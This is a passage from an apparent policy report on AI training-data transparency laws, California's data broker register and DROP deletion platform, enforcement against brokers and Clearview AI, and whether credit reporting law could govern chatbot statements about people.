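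Whether AB 2013 survives depends largely on how strictly a court examines it. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California relies on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case that set a more lenient test for laws requiring businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal chose a standard in between, treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, and refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

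xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By November 28 the court had not published a decision, and AB 2013 remains in force.

The appeal could affect more than training data. xAI argues that the *Zauderer* test should apply only to rules against misleading advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warns that this argument would endanger other AI transparency laws in California and New York, and perhaps disclosure rules in unrelated industries. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief in support of California, takes the opposite position, that courts should review laws requiring accurate information about commercial products leniently. A register of model developers would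 also compel disclosure. If xAI won on its broad argument, the state could probably still ask developers for a name and address, but questions about their data would be much harder to defend.

### The European template

The European Union's AI Act also requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission published a standard template for these summaries in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

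The template is more specific than AB 2013 about web data. A developer that scraped websites must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied (smaller companies can list fewer). It must also name the large public datasets it used, describe its crawlers, and say whether it trained on data from its own users. Unlike AB 2013, the AI Act has its own penalties. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

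If a developer had scraped a million domains, its list would have 100,000 entries. A big people-search site could well be among them, and Pruitt would then know that the developer had copied pages from a site that has a page about her, but not whether it had copied that page. A small county's website might supply too little text to make the list. The Commission designed the template mainly for copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their website or book, and the template doesn't require a breakdown of personal data.

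| What Pruitt might want to know | California's broker register | AB 2013 summary | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies have to disclose? | Those that have registered | No list | No list |
| Did a broker sell data to an AI developer? | Yes or no, without the buyer's name | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | In general terms |
| Did the developer copy a certain website? | Not covered | Only if the developer chooses to name it | Yes, if the site is among the largest sources |
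| Is her phone number in the data? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

### What a register of developers would add

A broker register is most useful for revealing companies that people have never heard of. A register that covered only frontier developers would list a few companies that are already well known, and anyone who wants to complain about ChatGPT knows which company to write to.

A wider register would do more, because no official list shows which companies AB 2013 already covers. There may be thousands, including any company that substantially modifies someone else's model and offers the result to the public. If a small company hasn't posted a summary, an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt, as with New York's hiring software. With a list, researchers could visit each developer's website and count the missing summaries, as Gueorguieva and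 colleagues did for brokers.

A register of frontier developers would be useful only if the state asked better questions. The most useful one would be which brokers sold each developer personal data. CalPrivacy could then compare the developers' answers with what the brokers reported. If a developer named a broker that had told the state it sold nothing to AI companies, the agency could ask both to explain the discrepancy. To catch a developer that left a broker out, the state would also have to make brokers name their AI customers, which SB 361 does not do.

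The form could also cover whether a developer trains on its users' chats by default, whether it removes phone numbers and addresses from text before training, and how many people have asked it to stop a chatbot from giving out their details. Some of this is already public, but it is scattered across the policies and notices that King and colleagues had to collect. A yearly form with the same questions for every developer would let people compare companies and notice when one changed its practice.

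California's experience with brokers suggests that such a form should record unanswered questions as blank and require every figure to cover the same year, and that companies should face a penalty for missing answers. The fine would also have to be larger than California's, because $73,000 a year is a serious expense for a small broker but almost nothing to a frontier developer. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, would be harder to ignore.

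The best argument against asking developers for more information is that it could expose trade secrets. A full list of sources might help competitors, and a developer might reasonably object to publishing what it paid for a dataset. But the state could keep sensitive answers confidential, and answers about filters or complaints would reveal little about where a developer finds good data. Those answers also matter most to someone like Pruitt, who wants the chatbot to stop repeating her number and doesn't care which archive it came from.

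In California, brokers must set up an account on DROP, the state's deletion request platform, when they register, so the register also serves as the list of brokers that receive requests. A register of developers could be used to deliver deletion requests in the same way, but that would only help if the developers could act on them.

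## What happens when people ask data brokers to delete their data?

Until 2026, a Californian who wanted data brokers to delete her information had to write to each one separately, and many never answered. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect and act on requests sent through DROP, the state's deletion request platform. Brokers report deleting at least some data for nearly everyone who has used it, but independent audits of those reports don't start until 2028.

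### One request at a time

Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, tried to contact every broker on California's 2024 register for their paper *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*. One team member, a California resident, asked each broker for a copy of any information it held about them. The register had 543 entries, but some were duplicates and some brokers could not be contacted, so 454 received a request.

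The team asked for copies of data rather than deletion because a broker can claim to have deleted someone's data without looking for it, but has to search its records to answer an access request honestly. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about deletion, though a company that ignores access requests may well ignore deletion requests too.

Of the 454 brokers, 195 (43%) never answered, although California gives them 45 days to respond. Another 5% answered late. The count excludes 29 brokers with dead websites, bouncing email addresses or similar obstacles. Including them as failures would raise the share that never answered to 46%. Brokers with an online form answered 71.5% of requests, while those that took requests by email answered 42.4%.

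Brokers also asked for personal information before they would share any data. Nearly all asked for a name and email address, 42% asked for at least part of a home address, and 45 brokers asked for something sensitive, such as a signature, a selfie or a Social Security number. Six asked for the full Social Security number, and four of those never replied. Four brokers added the researcher to their marketing lists. Another sent the researcher most of a housemate's driver's licence number, which the researcher had not requested.

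Only 22 brokers sent any information about the researcher, and eight of those sent only details from the request itself or a list of general categories. The researcher had created a new email address for the study, which no broker could have had on file. Some brokers may therefore have failed to find records they held, and the team had no way to check.

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the request process at 250 of the 522 brokers on the 2025 register. They sampled 50 brokers that had published no request figures and 200 that had, spread evenly from those with few requests to those with many, and weighted the results to represent the whole register. An estimated 43% of brokers did not let people exercise all six of their rights under California law. Deletion was one of the easier rights to find, and 88% of brokers offered it, so people who only want their data deleted would be unable to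 request this from about one broker in eight.

About 64% of brokers had at least one feature that made requests harder. The most common was requiring people to enter the same details in several forms (43%). About a fifth asked for something sensitive or hard to find, such as a device's advertising ID, and about a fifth used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots. One broker set eight in a row. The paper acknowledges that some identity checks protect people from impostors. That is a good reason to check someone who wants a copy of a file, but a weaker reason to check someone who wants it deleted, because an impostor gets nothing from a deletion.

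Brokers that published their figures said they had granted more than 80% of deletion requests. That doesn't contradict the Irvine results, because nearly half of brokers published no figures, and brokers don't count requests that bounce.

People-search sites may answer more reliably than other brokers. Van Kempen and colleagues report that an earlier study of 20 such sites, by Take and colleagues, got replies from at least 82%, though it also found complications with deletion. Companies such as DeleteMe and Optery can save customers hours of form-filling by sending requests for them, but they can't make a broker reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most of these services don't publish a full list of the brokers they contact, so customers can't easily tell which ones were missed.

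Even a broker that answered promptly may have had no duty to delete much, because the CCPA's deletion right has covered only data collected directly from the person. A law passed in September 2026 will require businesses to delete a person's data on request no matter who first collected it (Appel, 2026, *New California law expands personal data deletion mandate for businesses*). CalPrivacy sponsored the bill, according to its *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). The change isn't limited to brokers, so if a neighbour pastes Dolores Pruitt's phone number into a chatbot, Pruitt should in future be able to ask the developer to delete it from the stored chat. But she would still have to write to each company herself.

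### How DROP works

Pruitt first has to prove that she lives in California. A separate state system checks this and tells DROP only whether she passed, so she then has to enter her phone number and email address again, as CalPrivacy explains. She can add her name, date of birth and ZIP code, and identifiers for her phone, television and car. DROP immediately hashes each entry, turning it into a code that looks random. The same entry always produces the same code, but changing a single character produces a completely different one.

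Brokers must download new deletion requests at least every 45 days. The requests come in a separate list for each kind of identifier, such as phone numbers or email addresses. Under the rules reprinted in CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), a broker must download every list whose kind of identifier appears in its records, unless one list would find all the same people.

The broker must first put its own records into a standard format. If a people-search site has Pruitt's number as "+1 (559) 555-0142", it must reduce this to 5595550142, because the extra characters would change the code. It must also convert names to lowercase and remove spaces and accents. The broker then hashes its records by the same method and looks for codes that also appear on the list. For people identified by name, it hashes the first name, last name, date of birth and ZIP code separately, joins the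 four codes and hashes the result.

If the site still has the ZIP code of Pruitt's previous home, the combined code won't match, even though everything else is right. A person reading the two entries would probably see that they described the same woman. Because one outdated detail can prevent a match, CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) encourages people to enter more identifiers.

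Hashing also protects phone numbers less than it seems to, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. A broker that knows the method could in principle hash them all and compare the results with the list to recover the phone numbers. The rules forbid brokers from using the lists for anything except handling requests.

When a code matches, the broker must delete everything it links to that identifier, not just the identifier. If Pruitt's phone number matches, the broker should also delete her address, her shopping history and any guess about her income, unless an exemption applies. The broker must tell its contractors to delete the data too. If the number matches more than one person, perhaps because Pruitt and her husband share a landline, the broker doesn't delete anything but must stop selling or sharing information about both of them. This is because it can't tell who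 made the request and isn't allowed to contact her to ask.

Deleting a record once would achieve little if the broker bought the same data again the following month, so each broker keeps a suppression list with just enough information to recognise people who have asked for deletion. The broker must check newly collected data against this list before selling or sharing the data, even if it found nothing about Pruitt the first time. She only needs to make one request, but brokers have to keep a small record of her for as long as that request stands.

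### What a broker may keep

The most important exemption covers publicly available information. It would let a people-search site keep the number it took from Pruitt's porch permit, though the site would still have to delete an estimate of her income based on her shopping. The exemption weakens DROP against the brokers that strangers are most likely to use to find someone.

Brokers may also keep what a person gave them directly as a customer. The Delete Act incorporates the CCPA's exceptions, including some for medical information, according to LexBlog. It also lets brokers keep data they reasonably need for certain purposes listed in the CCPA. Data in backups can stay until the broker restores the backup or uses it commercially. A broker may also satisfy a deletion request without erasing the data, by removing whatever identifies the person or merging her data into group totals.

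Within 45 days of downloading a request, the broker must report the outcome, which the person can then look up.

| Status in DROP | What the broker found | What it may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | A match, with at least some data it had to delete | Exempt data and backups |
| Opted out of sale | Several people with the same identifier | Everything, but it may not sell or share it |
| Exempted | A match, but only exempt data | Everything |
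| Record not found | No match | Possibly a record under a different identifier |
| Pending | Nothing yet | Everything |

### Results since August 2026

DROP has grown quickly. It had received 345,000 requests by July 15, 2026 (CalPrivacy, 2026). On August 25, MLex reported that more than 500,000 Californians had sought to delete their data (*Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers*, 2026). On November 24, Smalley put the number of users above 600,000 (*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026). That is still only about 1.5% of the state's population.

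By early October, 99% of users had had at least one broker report deleting their data, and 70% had had 100 or more do so. Tobin (2026) collects the agency's later figures in *The Fine Print*, a blog series from the privacy company Sirveil. By mid-October, more than 150 brokers had deleted a typical user's data. By late November, deletions averaged more than 200 per user and totaled over 120 million.

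The later figure may not mean that 200 brokers deleted a typical user's data, because the rules have brokers report a status for each identifier. A broker that matched both Pruitt's email address and her phone number might count as two deletions. Tobin points out that the agency's November release did not explain how it counted. The mid-October figure is easier to interpret. DROP reached about 660 brokers at the time, so a typical user had data deleted by at least 23% of them. The share of brokers that found a match must be higher, because "exempted" and "opted out" also require a match, but the agency's figures aren't broken down by status.

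If these figures are accurate, DROP finds far more data than the Irvine researcher did. Some of the gap may be because that study used a new email address, and some because brokers held data but didn't admit it. People who sign up for DROP also supply several identifiers, 3.8 on average in July.

Even so, advertising brokers are likely to miss many people. The NAI, an advertising trade body, told CalPrivacy that its members had trouble matching identifiers (NAI, 2026). Some recognise people by their devices, but only a third of requests in July included an identifier for a phone, television or car. If Pruitt had left her phone's advertising ID off her request, a broker that knew her only by that ID would truthfully report "record not found" and could go on selling her data.

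A more basic weakness is that all these figures come from the brokers. In June 2026, before processing began, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether brokers would comply. A useful test would compare what a broker sells about a person before and after it reports a deletion. For people-search sites, anyone can do a rough version by searching for their own name twice, a few months apart, as Tobin suggests.

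### Audits and penalties

On November 13, 2026, CalPrivacy formally proposed rules for the audits due every three years. Each broker would have to hire an outside auditor (Appel, *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*, 2026). The agency has scheduled a public hearing for January 6, 2027 (CalPrivacy, *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations*, 2026).

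The agency's August draft would require an auditor to test each stage, from the formatting of records to the suppression list, and to check that a broker had also deleted profiles and inferences based on a person's data. The auditor could work from samples but could not rely mainly on statements from the broker's managers. Nobody who had helped design the broker's deletion system could audit it. These rules would address the weakness in the current figures, as long as auditors compare a sample of the reported statuses with the records themselves.

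The draft would also have brokers report "deleted" whenever they delete any data linked to an identifier, even if they keep the rest as exempt. If a people-search site deleted Pruitt's income estimate but kept her phone number and address, DROP would show her the same status as if the site had deleted her whole page.

The first audits would cover the two years to August 1, 2028, and brokers would have until that November to complete them. So for more than two years after the first deletions, the main check on brokers will be the threat of a fine. CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* puts the fine at $200 per day for each request that a broker fails to carry out. A broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days would owe $6 million (1,000 × 30 × $200), a thousand times the fine for failing to register over the same period. The agency can also charge the broker for its investigation.

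A fine on that scale should make it cheaper for almost any broker to build a working deletion system than to ignore the lists. It is a weaker deterrent for a broker that downloads the lists on time but matches them carelessly. Each wrong "record not found" could cost the broker $200 a day, but only if CalPrivacy discovers that the record existed. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) reports that the agency plans to review brokers' activity over the first 90 days, which could expose some of these errors before the audits do.

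### What DROP depends on

DROP works only on records that a broker can find by an identifier and erase one at a time. Pruitt's phone number is in the same row as her address and estimated income, so the broker knows what else to delete, and deleting that row leaves her neighbour's data intact. When a broker can find a number but can't tell whose data to erase, as with the shared landline, it has to keep the data and stop selling it. It can do this only because it can still pick out the two people's rows, and a trained model's weights have no such rows.

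## What has enforcement against data brokers achieved?

Enforcement has made some data brokers register and stopped a few from selling particular kinds of data. Most of the fines have been small, and the face-search company Clearview AI has ignored much larger ones from countries where it has no offices.

CalPrivacy is the most active state regulator. It had brought 17 actions against brokers by mid-November 2026, by its own count in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). None of the decisions described here concerns a deletion request sent through DROP, where fines could be much higher.

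### California's cases

In October 2024 the agency, then known as the CPPA, announced that it would look for brokers that missed the registration deadline. Two weeks later it fined Growbots and UpLead, which both supply data to sales teams. Those were the agency's first penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers Will Pay California Privacy Agency Nearly $70,000* (2024). Most of the later cases have also concerned registration.

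| Broker | What CalPrivacy alleged | Penalty | What the broker had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growbots (Nov 2024) | Registered 177 days late | $35,400 | Terms not published |
| UpLead (Nov 2024) | Registered 172 days late | $34,400 | Terms not published |
| PayDae, also called Infillion (late 2024) | Missed the deadline | $54,200 | Terms not published |
| The Data Group (late 2024) | Missed the deadline | $46,600 | Terms not published |
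| National Public Data (Feb 2025) | Did not register | $46,000 sought | Nothing announced with the claim |
| Background Alert (Feb 2025) | Missed the deadline | $50,000 if it stays open | Close through 2028 |
| Accurate Append (July 2025) | Missed the deadline | $55,400 | Pay the agency's legal costs if it breaks the settlement |
| ROR Partners (Nov 2025) | Did not register | $56,600, with overdue fees | Comply with the registration rules |
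| Datamasters (Dec 2025) | Did not register | $45,000 | Stop selling Californians' data |
| S&P Global (Dec 2025) | Registered 313 days late | $62,600 | Adopt registration procedures |
| Clarivate and DR/Decision Resources (June 2026) | Gave a wrong answer on the form | $10,800 each | Adopt registration procedures |
| WINR Data (June 2026) | Gave a wrong answer and incomplete company details | $12,200 | Adopt registration procedures |
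| LocateSmarter (Aug 2026) | Registered late and obstructed opt-outs | $116,490 | Change its opt-out process |
| Cybba (Aug 2026) | Missed the deadline | $52,400 | Publish figures on privacy requests |
| SalesIntel (Sept 2026) | Missed the deadline | $36,400 | Publish request figures and use DROP |

The remaining action was another early settlement over registration. Frankfurt Kurnit's *'Tis the Season* points out that the agency published neither complaints nor orders in its first cases. Outsiders could therefore see little beyond the settlement amounts.

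The $200 daily fine runs from February 1 until the broker registers, and good faith is no defence, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown*. The amount therefore depends on how late the broker registers, not on what it sold or how many people its data described. CPPA (2025) sought a $46,000 fine from National Public Data for failing to register, after a breach that reportedly exposed 2.9 billion records, including Social Security numbers. That is about $16 per million records, although the fine was not for the breach. ROR Partners, which used data on more than 262 million Americans, had to pay $56,600, according to National Law Review's *CPPA Fines Nevada Marketing Firm for Violation of California's Delete Act* (2025).

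Three of the fines were for a mistake that made the brokers look worse than they were. Clarivate and its affiliate DR/Decision Resources license the contact details of people who work in health care and the life sciences. Both stated on the form that they had sold or shared data with a foreign actor, overlooking the legal definition, which covers only the governments and companies of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In CalPrivacy's *Clarivate Analytics DR Decision Resources LLC Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026), each company agreed to pay $10,800, or 54 days of fines, counted from February 1 to the day Clarivate reported the error.

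WINR Data, an Australian company, made the same mistake and reported it too. It had also given the address of a Dutch subsidiary that was not a broker, according to CalPrivacy's *WinR Data PTY Ltd Order and Stipulated Final Order* (2026). Someone who wrote to that address would have reached the wrong company, which is a reason to insist on accuracy. But fining brokers that report their own mistakes gives others a reason to keep quiet, especially when the agency might never find the mistake itself.

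Three other cases involved more than paperwork violations. In one, LocateSmarter required people to give the last four digits of their Social Security numbers to opt out of the sale of their data. CalPrivacy acknowledged that only a handful of people had tried to opt out, but it still imposed the largest penalty of any broker in the table. The case was the agency's first against a broker under both the CCPA and the Delete Act.

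Datamasters sold marketing lists based on health conditions, ethnicity and age, according to Inside Privacy's *CalPrivacy Announces $45,000 Fine Against Data Broker for Delete Act Violations*. One kind of list named people with Alzheimer's disease. The company was accused only of failing to register, but Loeb & Loeb's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers' Failure to Register* (2026) reports that the settlement also required it to stop selling any personal information about Californians. This is probably the most useful result in the table, but it binds only Datamasters, and the Delete Act does not forbid a registered broker to sell a similar list.

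Background Alert, which had advertised that it could find "scary" amounts of information about people, agreed to close through 2028 or pay $50,000, according to Hunton's *CPPA Enforces Delete Act Against Data Brokers*. A profitable broker might well prefer paying that amount to closing.

### Are the fines large enough?

The 14 fixed penalties in the table add up to about $630,000. Hertz agreed to pay more than twice that in November 2026 for failing to honour browser signals opting people out of tracking. FedEx's fine was nearly $3 million. Both were CCPA cases, in which the agency isn't limited to fines of $200 a day.

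The registration fine is small for a large company. S&P Global was fined $62,600, and its 2024 revenue was about $14.2 billion, so it took in that much in less than two and a half minutes. Most of the other brokers are private companies that don't publish their revenue, and a $50,000 fine could hurt a small one.

A broker also has to consider its chances of getting caught. Fourteen of CalPrivacy's 17 actions involved a failure to register on time. If all 291 companies that EFF and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found missing from California's register should have been on it, roughly one in 20 has faced an action in two years. The typical registration fine is about $48,000, so the expected fine for not registering would be around $2,300, compared with a registration fee of $6,000 a year.

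Some of the 291 had no duty to register, so the odds of a fine were higher for those required to. But even if only half of them were breaking the law, not registering would still have cost less on average than one year's fee. DROP could reverse that, since its fines increase with every request a broker ignores. CalPrivacy's director, Tom Kemp, warned in CalPrivacy (2026) that brokers now face a growing risk of enforcement for this reason.

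### Have brokers changed their behaviour?

Some data brokers that had failed to register have since done so. Accurate Append registered only after investigators contacted it, according to CPPA's *Washington Data Broker Agrees to Pay Fine for Failing to Register* (2025). Cybba, which sells location and browsing data to advertisers, missed the January 2025 deadline but registered on time the following year, according to WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026). Sourcepoint's *CPPA Settles With Unregistered Data Brokers* (2024) reports a rise of about 5% in new registrations around the time of the first fines.

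The fines may also have contributed to the later growth of California's register, but the state tightened its definition of a direct relationship and launched DROP during the same period.

Cybba and SalesIntel both missed the January 2025 registration deadline, even though the agency had announced its search for unregistered brokers three months earlier and issued the first fines more than two months earlier. SalesIntel offers customers 54 million mobile phone numbers. Registering doesn't require it to sell fewer of them, but it now has to process deletion requests that come through DROP.

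### Texas, Vermont and the brokers' suppliers

Texas has taken action over data collection as well as missing paperwork. In 2025 it sued Allstate and Arity, in what Francis describes as the first lawsuit under a state's general privacy law. The state alleged that the companies paid app developers to add Arity's code to their apps, where it recorded people's driving and precise location. It also alleged that Arity used other data from the same developers to identify the drivers, and that the companies used the results for insurance. Francis's July 2026 survey mentions no penalty.

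California took a similar approach to General Motors' sales of driving data. In May 2026 the company agreed to pay $12.75 million, about 20 times the broker fines in the table combined. The regulators alleged that GM had collected the data through its OnStar service and sold it for use in insurance, an unrelated purpose. Cases against suppliers are attractive because they can stop data from reaching brokers.

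Vermont's law bars anyone, not only brokers, from acquiring brokered information by fraud or using it for stalking, harassment or unlawful discrimination. The state's attorney general sued Clearview AI in 2020, partly under the fraud rule. From January 2027, Vermont will also make brokers check their customers. Buyers will have to identify themselves and state their purpose, and brokers must refuse a sale if they have reasonable grounds to think the buyer will break the law or use the data for another purpose.

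### The FTC and location data

No federal law requires data brokers to register. The FTC has instead relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

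Location data fits the unfairness test well. Suppose a weather app passes Dolores Pruitt's location to a broker. If her phone spends every night at her house in Fresno and every Tuesday morning at a cancer clinic, a buyer can work out who she is and guess that she is ill. She can't reasonably avoid this if she doesn't know the app shares her location.

Between 2022 and 2024 the FTC brought cases against Kochava, X-Mode Social, InMarket Media, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. It alleged that each company had collected and sold personal data, or inferences from it, without adequate notice or consent. All five settled and accepted limits on selling "sensitive location data". In Mobilewalla's order, the term covers data accurate to within 1,850 feet that locates someone at a medical facility, religious organisation, union office, protest or certain other places.

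Kochava fought its case for four years and got easier terms in May 2026. Those terms leave prisons, union offices, protests, and venues that mainly serve LGBTQ people or particular ethnic groups off the list of sensitive places. They also let Kochava sell sensitive location data if it has a direct relationship with the person, who has expressly consented and asked for a service that uses the data.

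The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and its orders against the other four companies included no fines. The five orders still did more than most of California's penalties because they banned the harmful sales. But they bind only those five companies, so a competitor can keep selling the same data until the FTC brings another case.

Several states have banned such sales outright. Oregon did so for precise location data in 2025, and Virginia and Connecticut followed in 2026. New Jersey banned the sale of sensitive data more generally, but its regulators have said they will consider complaints about the law's lack of clarity when they enforce it, according to Law360.

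### Sales to foreign adversaries

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, which bans supplying sensitive data to foreign adversaries, gives the FTC stronger enforcement powers. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation without an earlier order against the company. The law's 16 categories of sensitive data include health conditions, private messages, religion, and a person's activity across different websites. The last category probably covers much of the data used in targeted advertising.

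So far the FTC has used the federal law only for warnings. It wrote to 13 brokers in February 2026 and had brought no formal case by July, Francis reports. EPIC counted 33 possible targets, brokers that had told California they dealt with foreign adversaries. Some may have sold data that the federal law doesn't cover, and the Clarivate and WINR cases show that a "yes" on California's form can be a mistake, but an investigation could settle both questions. A separate Justice Department rule, final since January 2025, bans brokers from selling sensitive data in bulk to the four countries that the federal law covers, and to Cuba and Venezuela.

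### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of people from the web and sells face searches, mainly to police. Its software turns each face into a faceprint, a set of numbers that describes the face, and stores the faceprint with a link to the page where the photograph appeared. When an officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software finds the stored faceprints closest to that person's. The database had about 3 billion images in 2020 and more than 30 billion by 2024.

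The company is a hard case because it resembles both a frontier developer and a people-search site. It scrapes the open web without asking the people concerned, as a frontier developer does, but it keeps separate entries that it can find and delete.

| Where | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Order to stop collecting and delete images (2021) | The regulator stopped pursuing the company in 2024 |
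| Italy | €20 million fine and deletion order (2022) | No announced payment by October 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million fine and deletion order (2022) | No announced payment by October 2025 |
| France | €20 million fine and deletion order (2022) | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and deletion order (2022) | One tribunal overturned it in 2023, and a higher one revived the case in 2025 |
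| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine (2024) | The company called the decision unenforceable |
| Illinois | Settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (2022) | The company accepted a ban on selling its database to most private businesses in the US |

EU fines against Clearview total almost €96 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that Clearview had ignored the fines. Clearview says EU law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. The lack of a presence there also leaves European regulators with little to seize.

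Deletion has gone no better. Clearview told Canadian regulators that it could not tell from a photograph alone whether the person was in Canada. This is a real difficulty because its index is organised by face, not country, but it doesn't prevent the company from removing someone who asks. Under the Illinois settlement, residents can send Clearview a photograph to have their face blocked from search results. The company then has to keep a faceprint of each person to recognise new pictures of them, much as a data broker keeps a suppression list.

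Illinois succeeded where Europe failed largely because American courts can enforce their orders against an American company. The state's biometric privacy law requires businesses to get consent before collecting a faceprint, and it lets individuals sue. In a separate class action, a federal judge approved a settlement in 2025 that gave class members a 23% stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $52 million, because the company could not afford a large cash payment. Neither settlement shut the index down, and police still use it.

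Large frontier developers would find it harder to ignore a European fine, because they have paying customers in Europe and several have offices there.

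## Could credit reporting law govern what a model says about a person?

Credit reporting law gives Americans much of the protection against credit bureaus that they might want against chatbots that make false statements about them. They can see what a bureau holds on them, make it investigate errors, and sue if it is careless. The law probably covers a tenant-screening service built on a language model. It probably doesn't cover a general chatbot, even one that gives a landlord a false answer about an applicant, because the chatbot's developer is not in the business of supplying information for decisions like the landlord's.

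### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

Before Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970, credit bureaus kept files on much more than debts. EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)* describes investigators who gathered gossip from neighbours about people's drinking, sexual orientation and encounters with the police, and who sometimes invented damaging details. Insurers and employers bought the reports. The people described in the reports had no right to see their files.

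The act regulates "consumer reports" from "consumer reporting agencies", and its text on GovInfo defines both terms. A consumer report is any communication from such an agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance or a job, or for another purpose listed in the act. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people in order to supply consumer reports to third parties. EPIC notes that courts have applied this definition to private detectives, debt collectors and college placement offices.

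An agency may supply a report only for a permissible purpose, such as lending, insurance, renting or hiring. It must take reasonable steps to check who the buyer is and what the report is for. It must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", but an agency that follows them can make a mistake without breaking the law.

People have a right to see their file, which is everything the agency has recorded and kept about them, however it is stored. If someone disputes an entry, the agency has 30 days to investigate, plus up to 15 more if the person sends relevant information during that time, according to the dispute provision on GovInfo. The agency must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

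Buyers of reports have duties too. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a report must tell her and name the agency that supplied it. An employer must send the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it.

The FCRA also lets people sue. A careless agency must compensate them for the harm it caused. One that breaks the law wilfully owes each person $100 to $1,000 even without proof of loss, and may also owe punitive damages. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals, after comparing only first and last names. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages for the false label, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, although their files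 were just as misleading, because nobody outside the company had seen them. Fliegel and Simons report in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (2026) that California's appeal courts disagree about whether plaintiffs in state court need to show such harm.

### Why purpose matters more than content

Suppose a company records that Dolores Pruitt once paid a plumber three months late. If the company sells this fact to lenders deciding whether to give her a loan, it is selling a consumer report. If a website collects the same fact for curious neighbours and nobody uses it to decide on a loan or a lease, the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't apply. That would be true even if the site published something far more sensitive, such as a diagnosis.

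Credit bureaus have profited from this distinction. The credit header at the top of a credit report contains a person's name, addresses, phone number and Social Security number. EPIC explains that the FTC let bureaus sell this information without FCRA protections because it did not relate to credit. But when Trans Union tried to sell marketers lists based on people's credit accounts, a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the lists were consumer reports. Marketing is not a permissible purpose under the FCRA, so the company could not sell them. The court also rejected Trans Union's argument that the First Amendment protected the sales.

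This design makes sense because accuracy checks and investigations are expensive, and the FCRA requires them where an error could lead to someone losing a home or a job. But the design depends on knowing what information is for. A people-search site or a credit bureau collects facts about Pruitt for a reason, whereas a frontier developer that scrapes the web has no particular use in mind for any fact about her.

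### A landlord asks a chatbot about Pruitt

Pruitt applies to rent an apartment. The landlord, who has a paid chatbot subscription, asks the chatbot whether she pays her rent on time. It replies that a previous landlord evicted her in 2019. This is false, but the landlord believes it and rejects her application.

| What the FCRA requires | Does the chatbot's answer qualify? |
|---|---|
| A communication of information | Yes, in any form |
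| A subject such as creditworthiness or reputation | Yes, an eviction bears on both |
| Use, expected use or collection for a decision on eligibility | Yes, since the landlord used it to reject her |
| A fee | Yes, the subscription |
| Regular assembling or evaluating of information on people | Arguable, since the chatbot may combine web pages about people but only when users ask |
| A purpose of supplying consumer reports | Probably not, since the developer sells a general assistant |

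The last element is the developer's best defence. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to supply consumer reports. A developer can know that some landlords will ask its chatbot about applicants without offering the product for that use.

If the developer isn't a consumer reporting agency, it has no FCRA duty to check the eviction or investigate Pruitt's complaint. The landlord also has no duty under the act to tell her about the answer, so she will probably never find out why she didn't get the apartment.

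The result depends on why the person is asking and how the developer markets the chatbot. If the person asking were just a curious neighbour, no eligibility decision would be involved and the FCRA would be irrelevant. If the developer advertised the chatbot as a way to check tenants, that would satisfy the purpose element, even if the developer called the product a general assistant.

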